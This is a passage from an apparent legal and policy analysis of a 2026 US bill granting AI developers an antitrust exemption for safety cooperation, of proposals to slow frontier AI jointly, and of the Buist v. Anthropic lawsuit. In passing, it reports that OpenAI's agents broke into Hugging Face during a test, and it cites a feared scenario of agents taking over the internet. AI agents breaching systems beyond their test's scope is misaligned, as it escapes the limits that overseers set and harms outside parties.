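The three developers who wanted 60 days for a repair to power-station software could therefore send their notice and start waiting on the same day. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, they could start after about three weeks at best. But section 708 requires the Attorney General to consider first whether a less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and the bill doesn't require anyone to do this.

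Agreements to limit *testing* may deserve protection when the tests themselves are risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so developers might reasonably agree to stop certain hacking tests until they can isolate the agents better. The same wording would be dangerous if companies used it to cap the time that each spends on safety checks. That would be a ceiling on safety, like the German car makers' tank sizes, and only the bill's rules about an agreement's purpose could prevent it.

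The delay provision also extends beyond the participants' own models. It refers to limiting "artificial intelligence" in general, and any company can take part, so cloud providers and developers could arguably agree not to rent computing power to anyone training a very large model without certain safeguards. This might improve safety, but it could also keep new developers out of the market, and the three largest cloud companies all hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. The sponsors' press release describes the provision as covering the deployment of "high-risk AI models", but the bill's text also covers training and is not limited to high-risk models.

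### Proving an exclusive purpose

The exemption is an affirmative defence. A company that is sued must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Despite the word "exclusive", the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes.

Suppose three developers hold back a model for 60 days, and an executive at one of them writes in an email that the delay will also let the company avoid cutting its prices. A court would have to decide whether protecting prices was one of the company's purposes or just a side effect, and the bill gives little guidance on this. The defence would almost never succeed if courts counted every foreseen benefit as a purpose, because almost any joint delay by the leading developers relieves some competitive pressure, but courts that accepted the companies'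 stated aims too readily would rarely reject it.

Companies would not have to prove that the restriction was necessary, effective or proportionate. If they agreed to wait a year for a repair that took 60 days, they could still claim the defence. A court might infer from the extra ten months that they had another purpose, but the delay alone would not defeat the defence. Under EU law, by contrast, companies have to show that a restriction is indispensable to achieving its benefits.

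As with any affirmative defence, a company might have to go through much of a lawsuit before a judge accepted its proof, especially as disputes about purpose usually depend on internal emails and testimony. The 2015 law has no clause that places this burden on companies, so the bill would reassure a nervous company lawyer less than the sponsors' comparison with that law suggests.

Companies that do not give notice get no protection for a joint delay. Even if the bill had been in force in September 2026, the defendants in *Buist* could not have relied on the delay provision to defend an agreement made through public statements alone.

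### Secret notices and limited injunctions

The Justice Department would have to keep every notice of a joint delay from the public, and could use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy makes sense for the power-station flaw, but it would also apply to notices with no dangerous details, and would continue after the flaw had been repaired. Customers might never learn why a product was late. Under the joint-research law, by contrast, the government publishes the parties' names and a general description of their work.

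Read literally, the restriction on use would prevent the Department from using the notices to prepare a criminal case or to report to Congress on how companies were using the exemption.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The bill would not protect the companies from an injunction if they fail to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, delaying a model that finds software flaws might harm the people who repair software more than it hinders attackers.

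Neither harm to competition, however severe, nor harm outside the six risks would be enough to stop an agreement with a genuine safety purpose. For example, if a delay held up medical research, the Attorney General could not consider the harm to patients who waited longer for treatment.

An earlier draft gave officials more power. On 18 June, Latta proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

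| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected conduct on delays** | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay | Coordinating and making agreements to delay |
| **Who receives the notice** | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| **Who can seek an injunction under the bill** | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
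| **When protection fails** | Either agency determines that companies are acting in bad faith or are "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | Companies cannot prove their purpose; for injunctions, also if the Attorney General shows an increase in risk |

The June version would have been easier to abuse politically, because an official could have removed a company's protection on their own determination. In July the sponsors improved on this by leaving the decision to the courts. But they also dropped the only ground on which serious harm to competition could have outweighed a sincere safety purpose. They could have kept that ground and let a judge apply it.

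### A price-fixing rule for sharing only

The sponsors' summary lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal", but the bill's rule against these practices applies only to the sharing provision. A company accused of fixing prices as part of a joint delay could argue that Congress deliberately chose not to apply the rule to the delay provision.

The June amendment had the same gap, so it is probably deliberate. A joint delay can easily resemble something on the prohibited list. If developers all refuse a suspected copier access to a new model, they are arguably organising a boycott. If they agree that one will supply hospitals during a restricted launch while another supplies power companies, they are dividing up customers. Applying the whole list to the delay provision could make much of the provision useless.

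Price fixing is harder to justify. Developers might argue that agreeing on a high price for advanced hacking tools would limit their use, which the delay provision covers. A court would probably doubt that this was their exclusive purpose, since they would also be collecting the higher price. Congress could rule out the argument by banning agreements on price, and exchanges of price and cost information, under both provisions. It could allow joint refusals to supply and temporary divisions of customers only where the notice describes them and the risk requires them.

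### If the market or the risks change

The bill has no sunset clause, market-share limit or scheduled review. Nor does it require companies to notify the Department again when circumstances change.

Suppose that in 2027 developers A and B agree to hold back each new model with advanced hacking skills for three months, and notify the Department. Developers C, D and E sell similar models without waiting. Customers can buy from those three instead, so the delay does them little harm but also adds little to public safety. By 2030 C, D and E have left the market. Every customer now has to wait three months, and the delay does much more to keep dangerous tools out of circulation. Yet A and B can continue under their 2027 notice without anyone reviewing the agreement.

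| Feature of the bill | If fewer developers remain | If the risks change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without approval | An old notice can cover an agreement that now affects the whole market | Companies can respond to a new danger on the same day, if it is on the list |
| List of six risks | The list stays the same | A new type of harm needs an act of Congress |
| Exclusive purpose | Companies gain more from a delay, so their motives are harder to judge | The defence should fail once the danger has passed, but somebody has to challenge the agreement |
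| No price-fixing rule for delays | Customers have fewer alternatives if companies coordinate prices or divide the market | Companies could keep terms that made sense only during an emergency |
| Secret notices | Fewer independent rivals are left to notice and complain | Outsiders cannot check whether the original danger still exists |
| Limited injunctions | The loss of competition is still not a reason to end a sincere agreement | The Attorney General can act if the delay now creates more covered risk than it prevents |

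The list of hostile countries is more flexible than the rest of the bill. It comes from a defence procurement statute, so if Congress changed the list in that statute, the bill's list would probably change too.

This exemption could become too broad as technology develops, whereas old exemptions often become too narrow. In 2026 relatively few models can give substantial help with an offensive cyber weapon. Open-weight models gain similar abilities within months, and ordinary office assistants may have them in a few years. Almost every new general-purpose model would then have the potential to cause a covered risk. The item about self-improvement could also cover more models as AI does more of the work in AI research. Companies could cite a hacking risk in a notice and delay models that their customers mostly wanted for other work.

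The bill does not require companies to say how much danger a new model would add to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking, holding back another one protects hardly anybody. Companies would still have to show that they were trying to reduce risk, but a judge could test that more easily if the notice had to compare the delayed model with those already on the market.

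### Has antitrust law held back safety work?

The bill would be less urgent if developers had other reasons for not cooperating. The best direct evidence that antitrust law is the obstacle comes from the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Just Security lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. He is in a good position to know what they discuss, but less able to know what each company would do if those concerns disappeared. The members also have a commercial reason to want the exemption, since they would benefit from a joint campaign against distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly begun sharing information by April, which suggests that legal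 doubts limited their cooperation but did not prevent it.

Employees of leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of cooperation, according to Just Security. Readers cannot check how many employees said so or which projects they meant, and an employee who was told that "legal won't allow it" may have been given a convenient excuse. Better evidence may be hard to get because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

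In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers would be unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees of rival developers. The Forum's information-sharing agreement and the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2025. Because these were formal projects with senior approval, the prediction could still be right about informal contact, such as a researcher phoning a counterpart at a rival developer.

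The joint tests in 2025 are weak evidence that AI companies fear competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without an exemption, even though they were among each other's closest competitors. As Felstead suggested, fear of regulators might explain why they tested only public models, but few companies would want to show a rival their next product even if the law allowed it. The joint-research law probably also covers such tests.

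Companies have reasons besides antitrust law to keep quiet. A developer that reports a serious flaw to its rivals risks embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits if the news gets out. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law can hardly be the main reason SpaceXAI has stayed out of the Forum, since six other large companies have joined. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

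No US authority is known to have taken action against AI developers for exchanging safety warnings or testing one another's models. When the government sued the car makers in 1969 over alleged delays, it let them go on sharing basic research and test methods. This record suggests that technical cooperation is fairly safe legally, but doesn't prove it, because lawyers may have blocked risky projects before the authorities had anything to investigate.

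There is reasonable evidence that antitrust worries have slowed joint work on distillation, but much less evidence that they have blocked ordinary safety research. Joint delays are different because lawyers' antitrust worries about them are well founded.

### The case for the bill and the main objections

Schnabel and Crane, who are closely involved in the bill, make the fullest case for it in their Just Security article. In 2025 they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, whose president is Tim Schnabel. The institute then advised the sponsors' offices on the bill and endorsed it.

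They argue that sharing information is not enough, because developers would still be under pressure to hurry and a distiller could still switch to a rival's comparable model. They therefore want developers to be able to agree on restricted launches.

They make a similar argument about government testing. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a developer releases a new frontier model, although earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Suppose three developers would each accept a 90-day review, but only if the others did. A developer that volunteered for 90 days alone could reach the market 60 days after rivals that accepted only 30. An agreement among the three to accept 90 days would solve this problem, but it would also be an agreement to delay products.

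The bill might not fully solve this problem either. Companies must name a specific covered risk in their notice, so an agreement to give the government 90 days with every new model might be too general. They would be safer if they limited it to models that showed signs of a particular danger, such as advanced hacking skills.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would rather have guidance than an exemption, and one saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" when a standards organisation might be enough. RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and several other commenters have asked the agencies for guidance, and in April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Schnabel and Crane agree that guidance would be a good first step, but point out that it cannot stop private or state lawsuits and that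 the existing procedures for official advice often take months.

Their reply is convincing for joint delays, especially since the *Buist* lawsuit, but less so for technical warnings. A subscriber suffers no obvious financial loss when one developer tells another about a dangerous flaw, so few private plaintiffs would have a reason to sue. A statute is therefore most needed for joint delays, where the bill's safeguards also matter most.

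Schnabel and Crane think those safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". Companies must keep controls on shared information, notify the Department of delays and prove their good faith in court. The threat of treble damages gives them a strong reason to be careful. But these safeguards only work if somebody discovers the abuse. The public cannot see the notices, and the Department does not have to investigate them. Its antitrust lawyers specialize in competition, so they may also struggle to tell whether a developer has exaggerated a risk from biological weapons.

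Another of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts would rather have the government regulate AI before harm occurs, because the major developers have shown that they lack the right incentives. A legal duty to delay dangerous models would need no antitrust exemption, and it would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. This is a strong argument for regulation, but it is not decisive against the bill, because Congress has not passed such a law and a flaw in power-station software may need a response within a week. Regulation and the bill could work together if the exemption for a delay ended once regulators had set a rule for the same risk.

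### Progress in Congress

Supporters first tried to attach an exemption to the defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in 2026. That version apparently did not survive the negotiations, and it is unclear whether the bill's later text of 8 December includes any form of it.

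The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate version is S. 5105. Legislative trackers such as AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) recorded no action beyond its introduction in late July, and neither bill appears to have advanced since.

The bill has support in both parties. Its endorsers include Google, which said in the press release that it welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the published list of supporters. Huamani reports that the September proposals to slow AI development have since made any exemption more controversial, and that Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

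The sharing provision probably has the better chance of becoming law, because it fits the administration's promise on distillation and does not let companies agree to delay their products. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the proposal, but they could correct the text first.

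## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development jointly

On 28 July 2026, five days after the AI security bill reached Congress, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By late September the heads of four competing developers had publicly supported slower progress, and four of their customers had sued the companies over it. The proposals behind the dispute range from steps a company could legally take immediately to measures that would need an act of Congress.

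### What each proposal asks for

Anthropic had raised the idea before the staff statement appeared. Its Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. The essay called for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

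The staff statement is more cautious. Its signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to pace automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary. The government could grant their request without changing antitrust law.

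Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories to the statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This later helped the subscribers' lawyers, who present the statement as an early sign of coordination between the companies.

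In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the central proposal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He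 thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

By "pacing", Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
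2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to the proposed limits on AI progress. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

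In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation, outlining a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit their speed so that AI does not reach full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. The essay describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's interest in a temporary pause a few months earlier. By November, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the industry in its *Accord on Super Intelligence*.

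| Proposal | What it asks for | What it would need from the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute essay | The option of a verified slowdown or pause by several developers | An exemption or a legal duty, if the developers agree to it among themselves |
| Staff statement, July | Government support for tools to pace AI | No antitrust protection |
| September essay, evaluators | Outside evaluators inside each developer | Nothing, if each company decides alone |
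| September essay, coordination between developers | Common standards and limits on progress | Perhaps guidance for the standards; an exemption or a legal duty for the limits |
| September essay, global coordination | Talks between governments | No antitrust protection |
| November essay | A law on frontier AI | New legislation, which companies could obey without an exemption |

### A waiver for conversations

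Amodei also asked for limited antitrust protection in September. According to Huamani, he wrote that the US government did not have to take part in talks between the companies, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver limited to conversations would not protect the agreement they were meant to produce. Suppose three developers meet under the waiver to discuss how long testing should take, then promise one another to release nothing for 90 days. If subscribers sued over the promise, the companies could not defend themselves by showing that the meeting was legal.

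Such a waiver would also bind subscribers only if officials used a power that Congress has given them, such as section 708 of the Defense Production Act, or if Congress passed a new exemption. The AI security bill would go further than Amodei's request because it covers both information sharing and agreements to delay.

### Would a verified joint pause be legal?

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to stop training models above a certain level of ability. An outside evaluator inspects their data centres, and training resumes once it confirms that the companies can reliably detect deceptive behaviour. The Anthropic Institute described a larger version of this pause, which would include developers in several countries.

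#### Is there an agreement?

The developers in this example plainly have an agreement. Felstead points out that they need firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but that all of these would help a plaintiff prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague pause would be easier to defend, but also much easier to cheat on.

It is harder to say whether a series of public statements amounts to an agreement. Anthropic's declaration that it would probably pause if its rivals did is not an agreement by itself. But if OpenAI and Google replied that they would do the same, and all three then stopped, a court could infer an agreement without a signed document. The companies would argue that each had decided independently after watching the others, which is legal.

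Inspections would weaken that answer, because a company that has decided on its own to stop has little reason to let its rivals check that it has. The companies' legal position would be stronger if the evaluator reported to the public or a regulator, and if each company had hired it for its own reasons.

#### Does the per se rule apply?

A joint slowdown may well violate competition law. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) as saying that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without examining their effects. A pause in training limits the development of new products and later reduces what customers can buy.

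The Court still applied the rule of reason in *NCAA*, which concerned televised college football. But AI developers would struggle to use the sports league's argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent. They would have to argue instead that their agreement is of a new kind. No court has much experience with a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, and a judge might want to examine the effects before condemning it.

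A pause that applied only to a developer whose model had failed the test would be easier to defend than a halt for everyone, because each company could return to the market through its own work. Amodei's coordination step contains both kinds of rule. Its common safety standards might qualify for the rule of reason if companies could still compete to meet them quickly. Its limit on the rate of progress is closer to a restriction on output, even if training never stops.

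#### Which benefits count?

Under the rule of reason, the developers could try to justify slowing development jointly, but they could still lose. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court weighs benefits to competition, and safety that comes from suppressing competition does not count as one. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, but he does not predict that it would.

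The developers could instead argue that their agreement benefits competition. Customers might buy AI more confidently if an evaluator had checked it, and could compare models more easily if everyone used the same tests. These are good reasons for joint testing, but the developers could test models and publish the results without stopping work on new ones. So the pause would probably fail under the rule of reason too, unless a court made an exception for catastrophic risks.

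AI developers that slowed development jointly might spend years defending class actions and suits by state attorneys general, with treble damages at stake, even if they eventually won. Felstead argues that this risk discourages cooperation whether or not courts would uphold it.

#### What if the government orders it?

A statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified abilities would largely remove the difficulty. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November outline is an attempt to start on such a law.

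The order would have to be fairly specific. If Congress only told developers to proceed at a safe pace and they met to decide what that pace was, their decision could be a new agreement between competitors. An informal request from the White House might help explain why each company slowed down, but it would not excuse a deal among them.

#### What if each company acts alone?

A developer can slow down on its own without an exemption, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and it can announce its reasons. It risks breaking competition law when it makes its restraint depend on its rivals' promises. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators was clearly unilateral, but the Anthropic Institute's offer to pause if others did was a step towards an agreement.

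### Why developers do not want to slow down alone

Supporters of coordination reply that a developer that slowed down alone would lose the market to less careful rivals. The Anthropic Institute argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the rest of the world time to decide what to do. Signatories of the staff statement made a similar point.

Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for two developers, A and B, where a higher score means a better outcome for that developer.

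| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| **A slows down** | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. If B slows down, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They each score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they could trust each other to slow down.

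Felstead gives the example of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for a six-month pause in training and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow, but that may be only part of the explanation. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A company that saw no use for a pause would have ignored the letter even if it had trusted its rivals to comply.

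A prisoner's dilemma between developers also does not by itself justify letting them agree to slow down. Two shops that would both earn more by keeping prices high are in the same position, because each gains by undercutting the other. Customers benefit from the price cuts, so competition law deliberately stops the shops from making a deal. The argument for an AI exemption therefore has to rest on the harm that a race would do to other people, not only on the developers' preference for avoiding one.

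An agreement to slow down among American developers would also leave them competing with foreign ones. Suppose the US lead is five months, the middle of the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, and the American companies halve their speed while foreign ones don't slow down. The foreign developers catch up after ten months. By then the Americans have made five months' worth of normal progress, so they have delayed the most advanced models by only five months.

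A different speed would change how long foreign developers take to catch up, but not the length of this delay. Under these assumptions, an American slowdown cannot postpone the most capable models by more than the companies' initial lead, which is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because foreign developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly. It still shows why Amodei's plan includes coordination with China and continued export controls. The Anthropic Institute likewise warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up.

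### The subscribers' lawsuit

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies have already gone beyond separate decisions and made an agreement. Their complaint, which makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, describes a bargain that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as quoted by Stan.

#### The alleged agreement

In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's September essay was the proposal. Levine summarises what they say happened next:

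- **12 September.** Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.
- **14 September.** Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
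- **15 September.** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

This is unusually open evidence for an antitrust case, but it is unclear what the companies agreed to. Altman made the most definite promise, which concerned the first step of Amodei's plan, access for outside evaluators. A developer can grant that access without slowing its model releases. The essay said that some coordination on limiting progress would need government support. The companies can therefore argue that they agreed on what to ask the government for. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, US courts generally protect joint requests to government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

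If the working group's members compared training plans or release dates, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case than they have from the public posts alone. Discussions about how to test models might instead help the defence. The evidence also differs between defendants. Lehane's confirmation covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the case against SpaceXAI depends more heavily on Musk's short post.

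According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The request is weak evidence of that knowledge, since a careful company would ask for permission before doing something legally doubtful. Whether going ahead shows intent depends on what the companies went ahead with. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption, quoted by Huamani, could refer to evaluators and testing, which don't need one.

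#### The alleged loss

Price-fixing plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they pay the same price for a product that is improving too slowly, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and competition would have produced a service worth $2 a month more. The subscriber would lose $24 over a year, and treble damages would be $72, which would add up to a large total across millions of subscribers.

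To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They would also have to separate the agreement's effect from the effects of technical problems, shortages of computing power and delays each company chose for itself.

The plaintiffs have not yet identified any product that came out late. According to Levine, they concede in the complaint that the effects have not appeared, because models take months to develop and the alleged agreement dates from September. This seriously weakens the claim for damages, but it matters less for the injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release.

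#### What the plaintiffs accept

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object if each company decides separately to slow down for safety, or if the companies ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

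#### Where the case stands

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four, but none had responded in court. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The first case conference is on 23 December, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case, an important precedent will be *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The plaintiffs in that case accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour was not enough because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

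The *Buist* plaintiffs can cite clearer statements than the *Twombly* plaintiffs could, but less conduct. The telephone companies in *Twombly* had stayed out of one another's territories, whereas the AI companies had not visibly slowed down by the time the subscribers sued. The judge may therefore have to decide whether supportive public statements and some meetings plausibly show a commitment.

### Opposition to an exemption

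Some politicians who want slower or safer AI do not want the companies to arrange it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, endorsed the staff statement in August but called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

President Trump rejected regulation as well. Huamani reports that in September he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why executives would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. His administration was more suspicious of the antitrust request, which it dismissed as an attempt to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, also opposes the request.

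The suspicion is reasonable for limits on progress. If the leading developers slow down together, each keeps its position and can spend less on defending it. Amodei's essay promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that the *Buist* plaintiffs quote against the companies. But developers outside the agreement could catch up during a slowdown. The members would be protected from these competitors only if they could also hold them back, for example by getting cloud companies to refuse them computing power.

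Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible if the exemption only substitutes for a law until Congress passes one. They are harder to reconcile if the companies want to keep the exemption afterwards, since a law that set the pace of development for everyone would leave them little reason to agree on one privately.

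Hanley and Rao, two critics of the request, call it a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The companies' behaviour so far is mixed evidence about their motives. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access without first getting an exemption, and Amodei now proposes a law that would restrict Anthropic too. But a large developer can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one, so it might support such a law partly for commercial reasons. Critics can oppose an exemption without settling this question, because even a sincere agreement can seriously harm customers.

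Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust experts preferred guidance to an exemption, and guidance would meet much of Amodei's request on conversations between developers. The agencies could say which subjects developers may discuss, who should attend, and how an evaluator can report results without revealing a company's plans. Felstead also wants guidance, including on when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and would accept only a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

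Guidance would be less useful for a joint limit on progress, because it would not stop a lawsuit like *Buist*. A developer that wanted protection from lawsuits by its own subscribers would still need a statute, or would have to slow down alone.

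## What the cases have in common and the criteria they suggest

The table compares eight past and present rules with the 2026 bill on AI security cooperation. It omits the two groups of car makers because neither had an exemption.

| Rule | Covered conduct | Market test | Supervision | Expiry | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity law, 2015 | Sharing threat information, defences and help | None | None | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | Act of Congress |
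| US joint-research law, 1984 | Research, production and standards | None, but courts weigh the effects | Notice, to limit damages | None | Courts judge each venture on its facts |
| US collaboration guidelines, 2000–2024 | Most joint projects | 20% share, or three rival research efforts | None | None | Agencies could withdraw them at once |
| EU research exemption, 2023 | Joint research | 25% share | None routinely | 30 June 2035 | Grace period above the limit; authorities can withdraw it |
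| Section 708 defence agreements | Agreements that the government starts | No milder alternative | Officials attend every meeting | Five years per agreement | Officials can change or end an agreement |
| Australian authorisation | Conduct that the ACCC approves | Public benefit outweighs harm | Conditions set by the ACCC | Often five years | ACCC can revoke after a material change |
| EU shipping exemption, 1995–2024 | Sharing ships | 30% share | None routinely | Fixed terms, renewed five times | Commission could withdraw it from one consortium |
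| US insurance exemption, 1945 | The business of insurance | None | State rules, even if weakly enforced | None | Act of Congress |
| AI security bill, 2026 | Sharing on six risks; joint delays | None | Notice of delays | None | Injunction if a delay adds to the risks |

### Patterns and exceptions

Companies that want to restrict competition more severely usually have to accept closer supervision. They can exchange cyber warnings without notifying anyone, but to divide up production under section 708 they must let a federal employee attend their meetings. The insurance exemption broke this pattern, because insurers could set prices together under state rules that nobody enforced well. The AI bill would break it too, since developers could delay products after sending a notice that no official has to approve.

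The numerical market tests all measure competition, not whether the reason for the exemption still holds. Officials have considered that question mainly when judging agreements one at a time, as the ACCC did with infant formula.

Exemptions have tended to end only when their users had to justify them, rather than critics having to make the case against them. The joint-research law, a partial exception, has lasted four decades without an expiry date or an obvious scandal, probably because a court can still condemn a harmful venture. When an exemption leaves courts that power, its protection is weak and an expiry date matters less.

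Authorities that intervened usually let the technical cooperation continue and removed the restrictions on competition. Health insurers can still pool data on past losses, and both groups of car makers could go on sharing some engineering work. By contrast, each time the US cybersecurity law lapsed, harmless exchanges lost protection along with everything else it covered.

These nine rules are a small sample from very different industries, and several had nothing to do with safety. The sample is more useful for understanding how exemptions go wrong than for deciding how much protection AI developers need.

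### The American criteria

The most detailed American criteria are in the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (2007). Congress created the commission in 2002 to study whether antitrust law needed updating. The commission counted about thirty exemptions. It advised Congress to grant them rarely, and only for as long as supporters can make a clear case that the conduct would otherwise expose companies to antitrust liability and that it is necessary for a specific social goal that outweighs the benefits of competition.

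Supporters of an exemption carry the burden of proof partly because of how lobbying works. A company that stands to gain $50 million from an exemption will lobby for it, but ten million customers who would each lose five dollars will not lobby against it. Customers' combined losses can still be large. The commission cites a study of American trucking that found antitrust immunity had raised rates for part-load freight by about 12%.

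If Congress does grant an exemption, the commission recommends the mildest form that works, such as a limit on damages. Congress should set an end date and, before any vote on renewal, get a report from the FTC on how the exemption affects competition. Courts should read exemptions narrowly.

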